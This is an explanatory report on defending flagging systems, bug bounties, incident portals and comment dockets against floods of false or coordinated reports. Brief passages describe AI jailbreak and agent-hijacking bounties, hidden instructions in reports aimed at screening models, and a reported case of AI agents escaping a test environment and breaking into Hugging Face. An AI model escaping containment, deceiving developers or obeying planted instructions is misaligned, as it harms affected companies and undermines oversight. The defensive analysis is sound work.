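Here μ is the overall mean, i_u measures how generous the rater is, and i_n measures how helpful the note is. The last term is the product of two viewpoint factors, one for the rater and one for the note, and is positive when their viewpoints match and negative when they clash. The system estimates all these numbers from the ratings, without asking anyone about their politics. X normally displays a note only if i_n is above 0.40.

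For example, suppose μ is 0.17 and the raters are neither generous nor harsh, so i_u is zero. Their past ratings place them at a viewpoint of either 0.8 or −0.8. If 100 people at 0.8 all rate a note helpful, either a high i_n or a matching viewpoint could explain it. The algorithm penalises large values, and the penalty is five times as heavy for i_n as for f_n. With the settings given by Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, it minimises

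(0.83 − i_n − 0.8f_n)² + 0.15i_n² + 0.03f_n²

The solution is i_n = 0.19 and f_n = 0.76. The algorithm attributes most of the support to shared viewpoint, and the note stays hidden.

Suppose that only 20 people rate the note, ten from each side, and all find it helpful. Any viewpoint factor that improved the prediction for one side would worsen it for the other, so f_n is zero and i_n is 0.83/1.15, or 0.72. X's live system pulls notes with few ratings more strongly towards zero, which would lower this score to about 0.55, still high enough for the note to be shown. The 100 one-sided ratings would still give about 0.19, and a million would give only 0.20.

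The formula is much weaker against new accounts. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) explain in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* that the algorithm places a rater with little history near the neutral point, where a rating has the most effect on the note's score. In the example, 20 unanimous newcomers at a viewpoint of zero would produce the same score as the 20 people from both sides. An operator who borrows the formula for flags therefore needs to require accounts to build a record before their flags count. X also requires at least four helpful ratings from each side of the viewpoint scale.

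### Tests against coordinated raters

An attacker can try to fake agreement by controlling accounts that appear to hold opposing views. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Gaming Consensus*, using simulations on X's published data. Several of the researchers work on Community Notes at xAI, X's parent company. Up to 10.7% of notes with below-median scores could have crossed the display threshold with fewer than ten added ratings. No note that scored below −0.05, the level at which X rates a note unhelpful, could be pushed over the threshold this way.

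The estimated cost was about $30 per note, nearly all of it for phone plans, because X requires each contributor to verify a phone number. These figures cover only the core formula. X also looks for accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes, and recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters. Both checks work better when an attacker reuses accounts. Other users may also notice a bad note once it appears and vote it down again.

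Selvam and colleagues also added a defence based on sampling. X asks some contributors to rate particular notes, and now recalculates each note's score using only the ratings it requested. If the new score differs too much from the original, the note doesn't appear. Attackers cannot choose which notes X asks them about, so if X asked 1% of contributors about each note, an attacker would need about 100 times as many accounts, raising the cost to roughly $3,000. This is probably the most useful part of the system for other operators to copy, since it also works with ordinary flags. For example, before removing a heavily flagged image, a gallery could ask 50 randomly chosen users whether it breaks the rules.

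Coordinated raters can also keep good notes from appearing. Truong and colleagues ran X's published algorithm on simulated ratings of 20,000 notes by 10,750 raters. When about 20% of the raters voted down helpful notes with one viewpoint, practically none of those notes appeared, while other notes were hardly affected. If honest raters were polarised or mostly rated notes from one side, as few as 5% could be enough. The algorithm excludes raters who often disagree with its final decisions, but this filter stopped working once there were enough bad raters to change those decisions.

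Across all of X, 20% of raters would have been about 230,000 of the 1.15 million in the June 2025 data. A campaign focused on one subject would probably need far fewer, because only its share of the people rating notes on that subject would matter. Truong and colleagues suggest watching for a sudden fall in the share of notes published from one viewpoint. In their simulation, that share fell from about 20% to 1%.

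Goyal and colleagues gave more weight to raters whose past ratings tracked a note's estimated quality after allowing for viewpoint. This method needed at least a quarter fewer ratings to reach the same accuracy. They also tested it by adding coordinated "not helpful" ratings to real data from the six months before the 2024 US election. The method reduced the shift in the targeted notes' scores by 8% to 39%, depending on the size of the attack, which is a worthwhile improvement but leaves most of the shift in place.

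Bridging can also miss campaigns that don't divide along political lines. X's algorithm uses a single viewpoint scale, which usually corresponds to politics. Fans of one chatbot who flag a rival's images may come from both political sides, so their campaign would look like broad agreement. Adding more scales could help, but Selvam and colleagues warn that the algorithm might then treat differences in writing style or humour as differences in viewpoint.

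### Slow decisions and AI note writers

Most notes never appear because publication requires broad agreement. In X's data up to January 2025, 7.9% of 1.85 million notes had reached helpful status, and 88.1% still needed more ratings. Truong and colleagues cite an average delay of 26 hours for notes that did appear, by which time most of a post's audience has usually seen it. The share rated helpful also fell, from 13.1% in March 2024 to 8.2% in May 2025. Meta reported publishing about 6% of its notes.

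A delay of that length would be unacceptable for an image that reveals someone's home address or a chatbot that encourages self-harm. Reports of such content should go straight to a trained reviewer. Bridging is better suited to disputes, such as whether a satirical image is misleading, where nobody is in immediate danger and a wrong removal would silence one side.

Since July 2025, X has let outside developers run AI programs that write notes. People still rate these notes, which must pass the same test as human-written ones. This removes the shortage of writers but gives raters more work. Notes in the January 2025 data had an average of 69 ratings each. If AI doubled the number of notes and the number of ratings stayed the same, that average would halve, and more notes would be left waiting for enough ratings. Truong and colleagues warn that AI writing tools might also make the system more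 vulnerable to coordination. An operator should therefore limit how many notes each program can submit, and raise the limit only for programs whose notes people find helpful.

### Notices under the EU's Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, regulates both removals and false reports. Article 16 requires hosting services to let anyone report illegal content electronically. A notice should explain why the content is illegal, give its exact location and normally include the sender's name and e-mail address. A service can be liable if it fails to act on a sufficiently precise notice, so an operator cannot deal with a flood by ignoring all notices. It must judge each notice on its merits, and receiving many copies of a notice is not evidence that the content is illegal.

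These rules clearly cover a public gallery of AI-generated images. They are harder to apply to a private chatbot answer, because the law was written for services that store or distribute content their users provide.

Under Article 22, national regulators can give expert, independent organisations the status of trusted flagger, and platforms must give their notices priority. This can help true reports get through when a flood fills the ordinary queue. *There is literally zero funding* (2026), a study of these organisations, found that the status made platforms more likely to act and faster to respond. But the organisations received no extra money for the work and had to use a different reporting channel for each platform. Public records of their activity were also poor, which makes it hard to check how accurate their notices are.

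Article 23 requires platforms to stop processing notices for a reasonable period from anyone who frequently submits manifestly unfounded ones, according to the text in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*. Platforms must first issue a warning and assess each case individually. The same rule applies to unfounded appeals. The rule works well against one person who sends 300 false notices, but poorly against 300 accounts that send one each, because no single account submits them frequently. An operator who can link the accounts to one party has a better case for treating them as a single sender.

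The European Commission requires platforms to publish how many notices they receive and how many users they suspend for misuse. Automattic, which owns Tumblr, listed about 120 notices of illegal content on Tumblr for the second half of 2025, including 38 about hate speech and 26 about terrorism. A team can read that many individually, but a single campaign on the scale of the Vietnamese one could send more in a day.

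## Running a bug bounty under a flood of reports

A moderator can often judge a flag in a minute or two, but checking a bug report can take hours, because someone has to find out whether the flaw exists. It therefore takes far fewer reports to use up a bounty's reviewing time than a flagging system's. The bounty's operator can turn some reports away, make reports quicker to check, or read them in a better order.

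### Triage as a queue

Suppose a team can review c reports a week and receives a. When a is greater than c, the backlog grows by a − c every week, without limit. Delays become serious even before that point, because reports arrive in bursts and some take much longer than others. In the simplest model from queueing theory, where arrivals and review times both vary at random, the average wait before anyone opens a report is

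a/(c(c − a)) weeks

The reporting desk in the earlier example can read 20 reports a week. When 15 arrive each week, the average wait is about a day. With 19 it is almost a week, and with 19.8 it is five weeks. A small increase in reports may therefore cause long delays for a team that seems busy but not overwhelmed.

The backlog also lasts much longer than the flood. In the earlier example, three weeks of flooding left the desk 285 reports behind. Once the flood stops, the desk can review only five more reports a week than it receives, so catching up takes 57 weeks.

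Reviewers who cannot read every report should prioritize them rather than read in order of arrival. They can start with reports from people with good records, or with claims that would be most dangerous if true. They should also read a random sample of the rest each week. If the team reserves five of its 20 weekly reviews for this sample, it will read 20 such reports in four weeks. Even if none of them proves genuine, up to 14% of the remaining reports could still be genuine (at the 95% confidence level), so the team should sample for longer before discarding them.

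### The cost of a true finding

If a review takes h hours and a share p of reports proves genuine, reviewers spend an average of h/p hours per genuine report. At three hours a review, that is 20 hours when 15% of reports are genuine and 60 hours when 5% are.

Now suppose that five reports out of 100 are genuine, and that a gate keeps out 80% of the false reports but also one of the genuine ones. The team reviews 23 reports instead of 100 and spends 69 hours instead of 300, or about 17 hours per finding. A team with only 69 hours could not have read all 100 reports anyway. It finds four genuine flaws with the gate, compared with an average of just over one if it had read 23 reports at random.

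A team with 300 hours available should use the gate only if saving 231 hours matters more than catching the flaw the gate misses. Gates therefore make most sense when the team already has more reports than it can review, and the operator should loosen them when volume falls.

The workload can also grow while reports get better. The share of curl's reports that were confirmed fell below 5%, then recovered to around 16% by April 2026 (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, *Copilot or Culprit?*, 2026). The OpenJS Foundation (2026), which supports Node.js and other JavaScript projects, published three confirmed vulnerabilities in the second half of 2025 and 49 in the first half of 2026. Its publishing service was new in 2025, which may explain part of the increase. On two of the foundation's projects, Express and Lodash, reviewers still reject 70% to 90% of reports. At three hours per report, they spend 10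 to 30 hours for every report they accept, before anyone starts on a fix.

### Bounties run by AI developers

OpenAI runs separate bounties for security flaws, for unsafe behaviour and for jailbreaks that could help someone make a biological weapon. In November 2026 it raised the rewards in its main bug bounty, and an exceptional critical finding can now earn up to $172,000 (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*).

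OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty pays up to $7,500 for severe problems that researchers can reproduce consistently, according to *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. OpenAI accepts reports of hijacked agents, of agents taking forbidden actions on OpenAI's website at scale, and of models revealing proprietary information about their reasoning. It excludes prompts that only make a model be rude or repeat what a search engine would find.

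Reviewers need a pass mark to apply the rule that a hijacking attack must work at least half the time. If they run the attack ten times and require at least five successes, they will reject 38% of attacks that work exactly half the time. Requiring only three successes would accept 95% of those attacks and still reject 93% of attacks that work one time in ten. The rule also excludes some dangerous attacks, since someone who tried a one-in-ten attack on 1,000 people's agents would hijack about 100 of them.

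In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned its biological bounty into a permanent private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience. Accepted applicants sign a non-disclosure agreement and look for a universal jailbreak, a single prompt that defeats the model's safeguards on every question in a test. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) required the prompt to get answers to five questions from a clean chat without triggering moderation. Reviewers can probably check such a claim in minutes by running the prompt, so a false report wastes little of their time.

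In May 2025, Anthropic opened an invitation-only bounty focused on Claude Opus 4's Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters meant to block dangerous requests and answers. The company also began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks for biological threats that people had found on public forums. In October 2026, Google stopped accepting reports about its open-source software, as Markovic (2026) explains in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*. Google has a separate reward programme for its AI products.

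OpenAI and Anthropic did not say in these announcements how many reports they receive or what share they confirm, so the evidence on floods comes from ordinary software. GitHub, for example, split its bounty into a public and a private scheme in July 2026 (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). The open programmes at AI companies probably attract the same kind of sender, since they offer similar or larger rewards, but the private ones are much less exposed to floods.

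### Signal scores and trial reports

HackerOne, a platform that hosts bounties for many organisations, gives each researcher a score called Signal. It is the average reputation the researcher earns per report, according to NodeSource's *Understanding Node.js’ New Signal Requirement for Security Reports*. Valid reports raise the score, and reports that reviewers mark as spam or not applicable lower it.

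Under HackerOne's current *Signal Requirements*, a researcher's score covers only the past 365 days, and an organisation can set any minimum score from −1.0 to 7.0. Most programmes have long used 0.0, which excludes people whose recent record is negative overall. HackerOne recommends 1.0 for teams that want fewer reports and warns that only a minority of active researchers score above 3.0.

Suppose a valid report adds seven points and an invalid one subtracts five. A researcher then needs half their reports to be valid to score 1.0, and two-thirds to score 3.0. Someone with 20 valid reports could have about 20 invalid ones rejected before falling below 1.0. They could send far more than 20 in a week, because the score falls only after reviewers close the reports. The program should therefore limit how many reports a researcher can have open at once, even one with an excellent record.

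People can still send three trial reports in total to programmes whose minimum they don't meet. Their allowance resets to three when reviewers accept any of their reports, or 90 days after they send the third. They also get one trial report back if it duplicates a valid report that was not yet public. An account that sends only false reports can therefore send about 12 a year.

This works well against one careless person but not against Sybil accounts. An attacker who wants to send 100 false reports needs 34 new accounts, which would cost $17 at 50 cents each. An organisation can ask HackerOne to allow each researcher only one open trial report, and the attacker would then need 100 accounts to send all 100 reports at once.

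HackerOne has published little about how much the score helps. Its older post, *Improving Public Bug Bounty Programs with Signal Requirements*, said that 28% of reports on the platform were spam or not applicable and that 10% of researchers sent half of these. Excluding those researchers would have removed 14 bad reports from every 100 submitted. But HackerOne published the post when it introduced the requirement, so the post has no data on the requirement's effect.

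Bad reports may also come from more people now. The 3,000 reports in which Liu and colleagues found signs of AI came from 2,316 accounts, an average of 1.3 reports each. Many of those reports were valid, so these figures don't measure spam. But a gate that screens people by their past reports has little information to use when most people send only one.

### What happened at Node.js

Node.js is a widely used program for running JavaScript outside a web browser, and volunteers handle its security reports. They received more than 30 between 15 December 2025 and 15 January 2026. NodeSource puts the usual number at six or seven a month. At three hours a report, the monthly workload would have risen from about 20 hours to more than 90. The surge also came around the end of the year, when Node.js warns that replies may take longer because volunteers are on holiday.

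Node.js responded by requiring a HackerOne Signal score of at least 1.0, which it announced in *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026). Researchers below the minimum could still contact the security team by direct message on Slack, a workplace chat service. At first, new researchers with no score could send a limited number of reports through HackerOne, but on 19 February Node.js ended this exception and told them to use Slack too.

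The second rule closes the gap that new accounts leave in a score-based gate, but it also requires a newcomer who finds a serious flaw to join a chat service and find the right volunteer before reporting it. NodeSource presents this as a chance to discuss a possible flaw before filing a formal report. A short conversation may expose someone who doesn't understand their own report, but an AI agent can also hold a conversation. Volunteers would also find a flood of direct messages harder to sort than forms.

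The number of reports did not fall after the first rule. It rose 4.6-fold in February, after AI agents that scan code became available, and 65 reports arrived in March. At three hours each, those would take 195 hours. The OpenJS Foundation counted 352 reports over the two years before April 2026, an average of almost 15 a month. That average includes the surge, but it still suggests the usual number was somewhat higher than NodeSource's six or seven.

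The gate may have worked despite these figures. More reports might have arrived without it, and many of the people using the new tools may already have had good scores. The foundation did not say how many of the March reports were valid or how many came through Slack. Node.js also stopped paying rewards when the Internet Bug Bounty, which had funded them, paused its programme, so any later fall in volume would have more than one possible cause.

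An earlier update from the OpenJS Foundation (2026) describes many of the reports as remarkably similar, probably because people were using the same models and tools. Most described bugs that were worth fixing but did not count as security flaws under the project's threat model, its statement of the attacks it tries to prevent. In February, the project's security lead proposed handling all reports in public, arguing that anyone with a capable model could find the same bugs.

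Handling reports publicly would let more people help with fixes and let senders check whether someone had already reported a bug. But an attacker could also read about a real flaw before users had a fix. The foundation called the proposal controversial, and the project was still discussing it in the spring. By the end of June, Node.js had stopped requiring a security embargo for most patches, so contributors could write and test a fix on the day a report arrived.

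### AI in 120,918 bug reports

Liu and colleagues provide the broadest evidence on AI and bug reports. They collected 120,918 reports from 101 open-source projects, covering January 2024 to September 2026. They chose 100 projects at random from a list of popular ones and added the Linux kernel. Two language models labelled each report, and three people settled the cases where the models disagreed.

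The share of reports with known or suspected AI involvement rose from 0.7% in 2024 to 8.3% in the third quarter of 2026. In most of these, AI had helped with a bug that a person had already run into. Reports of bugs that AI itself had found were rare but rose from 23 in 2025 to 372 in the first nine months of 2026.

Liu and colleagues found that reports with AI involvement were more complete than others, but no more likely to be valid when compared with reports from the same project and quarter. The type of AI help mattered more. When AI had helped to reproduce the bug, the odds of a valid verdict were 2.25 times as high as for similar reports without that help. If half of the similar reports were valid, 69% of the reports with that help would be. The odds were 1.42 times as high when AI had helped to diagnose the cause. When it had helped to write the report, they were 1.05 times as high,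 which is too close to 1 to indicate any difference.

AI-generated reproducers (the code or commands meant to trigger a bug) were less reliable than others. Maintainers rejected eight of 34, or 23.5%, compared with 5.1% of the rest. With so small a sample, the true rate for AI-generated reproducers could be much higher or lower. Maintainers also rejected about a third of the technical claims in reports of real bugs, so a wrong explanation is a poor reason to dismiss a report.

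The study cannot show that using AI to reproduce a bug makes a report more likely to be valid. People who reproduce a bug may be more careful in other ways, and some bugs are easier to reproduce because they are obvious. The researchers could count AI use only where someone mentioned or suspected it, so the comparison group includes some reports that AI helped to write.

Almost half the reports had no clear verdict. Among reports of bugs that AI had found itself, 62% had no clear verdict and fewer than one in five received any reply. The odds ratios cover only the reports that maintainers decided on, and nobody knows how many of the others were real. Maintainers may be neglecting these reports because they are exhausted, although Liu and colleagues suggest that they may simply have less reason to investigate a bug that no user has run into.

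The study used reports from public bug trackers, not from a flooded bounty. Most people who report bugs there want a fix rather than a reward, and the total number of reports stayed fairly steady. The researchers also left out projects with more than 4,000 reports or other requests over the period, and these may be the projects under the most pressure.

Liu and colleagues sent 53 reports of bugs found with AI, after testing each one on the latest version and having colleagues check it. Maintainers confirmed 37, rejected two and gave no clear verdict on the other 14. This is an impressive record, but the senders were specialists and sent no unchecked reports for comparison.

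### Reproducers and deposits

Requiring a reproducer gives reviewers code to run before they read a long argument. Node.js now accepts only examples written in JavaScript, because volunteers had to translate examples from Python and other languages before they could assess reports. The OpenJS Foundation says this one change removed a whole category of wasted work, but doesn't say how many hours it saved.

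Reviewers need to run the submitted code themselves, because the fake debugging session that curl received would have satisfied anyone who only checked that the report contained evidence. The code may be malicious, so they should run it on an isolated machine without passwords or private data. They should also test the current version of the software, since *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (Ding, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes reports that present an old, quietly fixed flaw as a new discovery.

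Suppose each test takes ten minutes and keeps out as many reports as the gate in the earlier example. Testing 100 reports takes about 17 hours, and reviewing the 23 that pass takes 69 hours. Each of the four findings then takes about 21 hours of work, still far below 60. If software runs the tests, the staff time per finding falls towards 17 hours. The rule can exclude flaws that appear only under rare conditions, so reviewers should be able to waive it for a report that explains why a reliable example is impossible.

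Deposits affect whether people send unchecked reports at all. If a report has a probability p of earning a reward R, and its sender loses a deposit D when it fails, sending it is profitable on average unless

D > pR/(1 − p)

When AI can write a report for almost nothing and no deposit is required, any chance of a reward makes the report worth sending. To deter a report with a 1% chance of success, the deposit has to exceed about $5 if the reward is $500, $76 if it is $7,500 and $505 if it is $50,000. Programmes that raise their rewards therefore attract more reports that are unlikely to succeed, unless sending a report also becomes harder in some other way.

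Some cryptocurrency audit contests take deposits, which their participants already have a way to pay. In other programs, a $505 deposit would shut out many honest people, so an operator could waive it for those with a good record and for anyone a trusted researcher recommends.

### Screening reports with AI

Language models can also help sort the queue. In *From Reviewers' Lens*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested this using 8,542 valid and 1,400 invalid public reports from HackerOne. GPT-5 classified 82% of the test reports correctly but caught only 28% of the invalid ones. Accepting every report would have been right 86% of the time.

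A much smaller model trained on HackerOne reports caught 43% of the invalid reports and kept 96% of the valid ones. If it did equally well on 100 reports with five genuine ones, it would leave about 55 false reports in the queue and reduce the time spent per finding from 60 hours to 37. GPT-5 is more than a year old, so these figures are a poor guide to current models. Organisations had also chosen to publish the HackerOne reports, so they probably differ from the reports that arrive during a flood.

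Many of the models' mistakes involved plausible reports about systems outside the programme's scope, which the models had not been given. Zheng and colleagues therefore studied why reviewers reject reports of leaked information. Many such reports are accurate but harmless. The sender may have found a version number anyone can look up, a test password that opens nothing, or a file the organisation meant to publish. Others concern another company's software or a deliberate design choice. Giving the models a list of these reasons helped them recognise invalid reports.

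Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in ordinary bug reports. Among invalid reports that involved AI, 25% described intended behaviour and 23% were out of scope. A submission form can catch some of these by asking which supported version has the flaw, what an attacker would gain, and whether the documentation describes the behaviour as intended. The answers also make reports easier to compare and group.

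Node.js already uses an AI model to compare each report with the project's threat model, earlier confirmed vulnerabilities and past reports, and to give reviewers a confidence score. The project has not published the tool's accuracy. Until an operator has measured how many genuine reports such a tool would reject, it is safer to use the score to decide what to read first and to include low-scoring reports in the weekly random selection. Reports may contain hidden instructions to the model, so a screening tool should not be able to close reports or read private ones from other senders.

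Human reviewers have biases too. Zheng and colleagues compared pairs of very similar reports that had received different verdicts, and found that researchers with better reputations tended to get more favorable verdicts in borderline cases. These researchers may also answer follow-up questions more fully, so the difference is not necessarily unfair. But a lenient verdict raises a researcher's reputation score, which may help their next report. An operator can use the score to order the queue but hide the score from the person who decides whether the flaw is real.

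### Bans and published rejections

HackerOne's *Reducing Noise* recommends marking bad reports as spam or not applicable, which lowers the sender's reputation, and banning people in extreme cases. The reputation system works only if reviewers record what was wrong with a report, though those short of time may be tempted to close it with a gentler label. A ban is appropriate for invented evidence or repeated copying. An honest mistake deserves a rejection and an explanation, since someone banned over one error may take their next discovery elsewhere.

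Bans do little to stop someone who can open another account, as some of curl's reporters did. They work better in programmes that check identities or require a reputation score, because the banned person loses something that takes time to replace.

Publishing rejected reports lets later senders see which claims have already failed, and it gave Zheng and colleagues the examples they needed to train a classifier. It can also supply material for more bad reports, as when one spam report in their collection reused a demonstration from an earlier public report. The operator should publish a report only after checking that it contains no real flaw or private data, and can usually leave out the sender's name. Public ridicule may discourage people who care about their reputation, including nervous beginners, but it won't deter someone using a throwaway account.

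## Incident-report and comment portals under mass campaigns

A bounty team can often test a report by running the code submitted with it, but a reviewer of an AI accident report usually can't repeat the accident and has to look for logs, documents or witnesses instead. Reviewers at incident portals are therefore easy to overwhelm, although there is no documented case of a coordinated campaign flooding any of the main portals. The evidence on what such a flood would do comes from other fields, mostly government comment dockets and complaint forms.

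### Where people report AI incidents

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database. According to its *Privacy Policy*, senders choose whether to give a name, and the names they give appear on a public leaderboard. Submissions join a review queue, where editors handle complete forms before bare links. Editors would therefore review a flood of complete AI-written forms before a link from someone without time to fill one in.

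Because the database requires a source for each entry, invented accidents are hard to enter, but a campaign could still distort the record with real ones. Suppose the database holds ten incidents for each of two companies, and people who dislike one company add 30 more that they found in old news stories. That company would then appear four times as accident-prone as its rival, even though its products have not changed.

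The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor gathers incidents from the news rather than from submissions. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, it relies on a service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. A campaign would have to get into reputable international news outlets before it could affect the monitor. An editor who sees a sudden rise in submissions could check whether the monitor shows one too. This comparison works only for trends because the main databases define incidents differently, as CSET points out.

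Under SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) runs an incident-reporting portal open to the public and to frontier developers, the companies that train the most powerful models. According to the text published by CounselStack, a report must give the date of the incident, a short description, the reasons it qualifies as a "critical safety incident", and whether it involved a developer's internal use of a model; the list does not include the sender's name. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page describes the portal as confidential, and the reports are exempt from public-records requests.

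Developers must report within 15 days of discovering an incident, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The office must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review the public's. In a flood, staff could set public reports aside to keep up with developers' reports. They could also leave a true public report unread, and outsiders might never find out. The office's yearly summary will cover only incidents it has reviewed, so a flood of unread reports would not appear there. The first summary is due on 1 January 2027, and California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists none filed so far.

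The office is currently more likely to receive too few developer reports than too many. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A state official told a hearing on 10 August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. The committee's chair said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

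Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* why the threshold is so high. Three of the four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm. The fourth occurs when a model deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour. New York and Illinois use the same definition.

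*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), published by the Governor of California in November 2026, announced recommendations that include wider incident reporting. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a policy research organisation, lists the triage of incident information among the choices California still has to make. A wider definition of reportable incidents would bring in more reports, so the state should decide how to sort them before the new definition takes effect.

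The EU AI Act has its own reporting duty for high-risk AI systems. Under Article 73, according to Latham & Watkins, a system's provider must notify national market surveillance authorities of serious incidents. The public has no part in this scheme, so a flood is unlikely. The European Commission published draft guidance and a reporting template and expected the duty to start in August 2026. An amending law then moved the deadlines for many high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). This change will probably delay most of these reports.

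Article 55 places a separate duty on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, who must report to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for such models. The Commission has made clear that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. At least one provider, OpenAI, has filed a report, though the law may not have required it (Hennis, 2026, *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*).

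The AI Office has three other reporting channels. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* takes anonymous reports in any EU language from people with a professional connection to a provider. Employees, contractors, shareholders and managers all qualify (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). Each sender gets a secure inbox where staff can ask follow-up questions without learning the sender's identity. Anyone else can use the form described in the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool*, but must give a name and contact details, the country and a detailed account of the alleged violation. Companies that build on another provider's model have a third form, which they must sign.

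Neither California nor the Commission appears to have published how many reports these channels have received, so an outsider could not tell from public records whether one of them had been flooded. The lack of documented cases is therefore only weak evidence that none has occurred.

### The 2017 net neutrality docket

In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) received more than 22 million public comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing particular websites. The New York Attorney General's office investigated the comments and concluded in *Fake Comments* (2021) that nearly 18 million were fake.

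About 8.5 million of the fakes supported repeal. They came from a campaign paid for by large broadband companies, which hired marketing firms to find people willing to sign a comment, often in return for a gift card or a chance to win a prize. Nearly all the firms fabricated the consent and used people's names without asking. The investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies knew this. Another 9.3 million fake comments opposed repeal under invented names. A 19-year-old college student used a program to send 7.7 million of them.

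People discovered the fraud when they found comments under their names that they had not written. The Attorney General's office then traced the comments through the firms' records, which took until 2021. The FCC had voted three to two for repeal in December 2017, and maintained that it weighed the arguments in the comments rather than counting the comments. Nothing suggests that the fake comments changed the result. Three of the marketing firms agreed in 2021 to pay $4.4 million, and three more agreed in 2023 to pay $615,000.

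Checking whether each name and address belonged to a real person might have exposed the student's comments, but it would have passed most of the marketing firms' comments, because those used real people's details. The only way to catch such fakes is to ask the people whose details were used. In December 2017, *The Wall Street Journal* surveyed people whose e-mail addresses appeared on a batch of identical comments. Of the roughly 2,750 who replied, 72% said they had not sent them.

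The FCC also misread a surge of real people as an attack. In May 2017 the comedian John Oliver urged television viewers to comment, and the FCC's website failed that night. The agency said attackers had deliberately overloaded it. Its inspector general found in 2018 that ordinary visitors, most of them responding to the programme, had caused the failure. To tell a surge of real visitors from an attack, an agency has to keep its server logs and examine them before making a public accusation.

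### Hoax floods of complaint forms

The people who flooded two state complaint forms openly said they wanted to make the forms useless. One was an online form that Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, opened in March 2023 for complaints about clinics that treated transgender patients. Opponents encouraged one another on social media to fill it with nonsense, including the script of *Bee Movie*, TechCrunch reported. The form went offline in April, but Bailey's investigation of the clinics continued, and a few weeks later the state passed a law restricting the treatment of minors.

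Utah opened a form in May 2024 for complaints under a new law on which toilets people could use in public buildings. Within about a week it had received more than 10,000 submissions, and the state auditor, John Dougall, told the Associated Press that none appeared legitimate. Dougall had criticised the legislature for the law, but it required his office to take complaints, and it remained in force after the flood.

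Both campaigns were easy to detect because the senders were joking and wanted people to know. Rejecting 10,000 jokes at ten seconds each takes about 28 hours. If each entry had named a real school, a plausible date and a believable witness, and a reviewer had needed 15 minutes to check it, reviewing all 10,000 would have taken 2,500 hours. Language models have made believable false reports nearly as easy to write as jokes.

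### Comments written by AI

In a student experiment, Weiss (2019) used an early language model to write 1,001 comments on an Idaho healthcare proposal and submitted them to the federal government's website. The generated comments made up more than half of all those received. *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished from Human Submissions* reports that people asked to sort them from human comments did no better than chance. Weiss told the agency, which removed the generated comments, so they did not affect the decision.

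In a later case, the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution in much of Southern California, proposed rules to reduce sales of gas furnaces and water heaters. The *Los Angeles Times* reported that more than 20,000 comments opposing the rules came through CiviClick, which sells an AI-powered campaigning platform. When the district's staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, at least three said they had not written to the agency and did not know about the messages.

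The district's board rejected the rules in June 2025 by seven votes to five. The vote was close enough that the comments may have mattered, but the board had also heard from industry, local officials and residents in person, and nobody can separate the effects. The three denials show that some comments lacked the named person's consent, but give little indication of how many did. If, for instance, five people had replied and three had denied writing, the share of fakes could be anywhere from 15% to 95%.

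Whether AI drafted a letter matters much less than whether the person whose name is on it agreed to send it.

### Checking a sample of named senders

An agency can estimate the share of fabricated comments by choosing senders at random and asking whether they wrote, or approved, what arrived in their name. If 60 of 200 contacted senders deny it, the estimate is 30%. The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7/200) = 0.064

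or about six points either way. In a docket of 10,000 comments, that means roughly 2,400 to 3,600 are fabricated. The margin depends almost entirely on the size of the sample, so 200 replies would be about as informative for a docket of ten million. Halving the margin takes four times as many replies.

Contacting 200 senders takes about 33 hours at ten minutes each. A smaller sample can show whether there is a problem at all. If 5% of comments are fabricated, 59 replies give a 95% chance that at least one person will deny having sent the comment.

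This calculation assumes that everyone replies. Suppose the agency contacts 200 people and hears from only 80, of whom 24 deny writing their comments. The share among those who replied is still 30%, with a margin of ten points, but the fabricated share of the whole sample could be anywhere from 12%, if the other 120 all wrote their comments, to 72%, if none of them did. Messages to fake addresses get no reply, while people angry that their names were misused may be especially likely to respond. Trying a second and third time to reach the same 200 people will usually improve the estimate more than writing once to another 200.

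The agency should also avoid relying on the contact details in the submission, because an attacker who supplies e-mail addresses they control can confirm every comment. A letter to an address found in another record is slower but much harder to intercept.

It helps to sample each group of similar comments separately. Say that 8,000 of the 10,000 comments came through one campaign platform and 2,000 arrived individually. The agency contacts 100 senders from each group, and 45 of the platform's senders deny writing, compared with five of the others. The estimate for the whole docket is then

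0.8 × 45% + 0.2 × 5% = 37%

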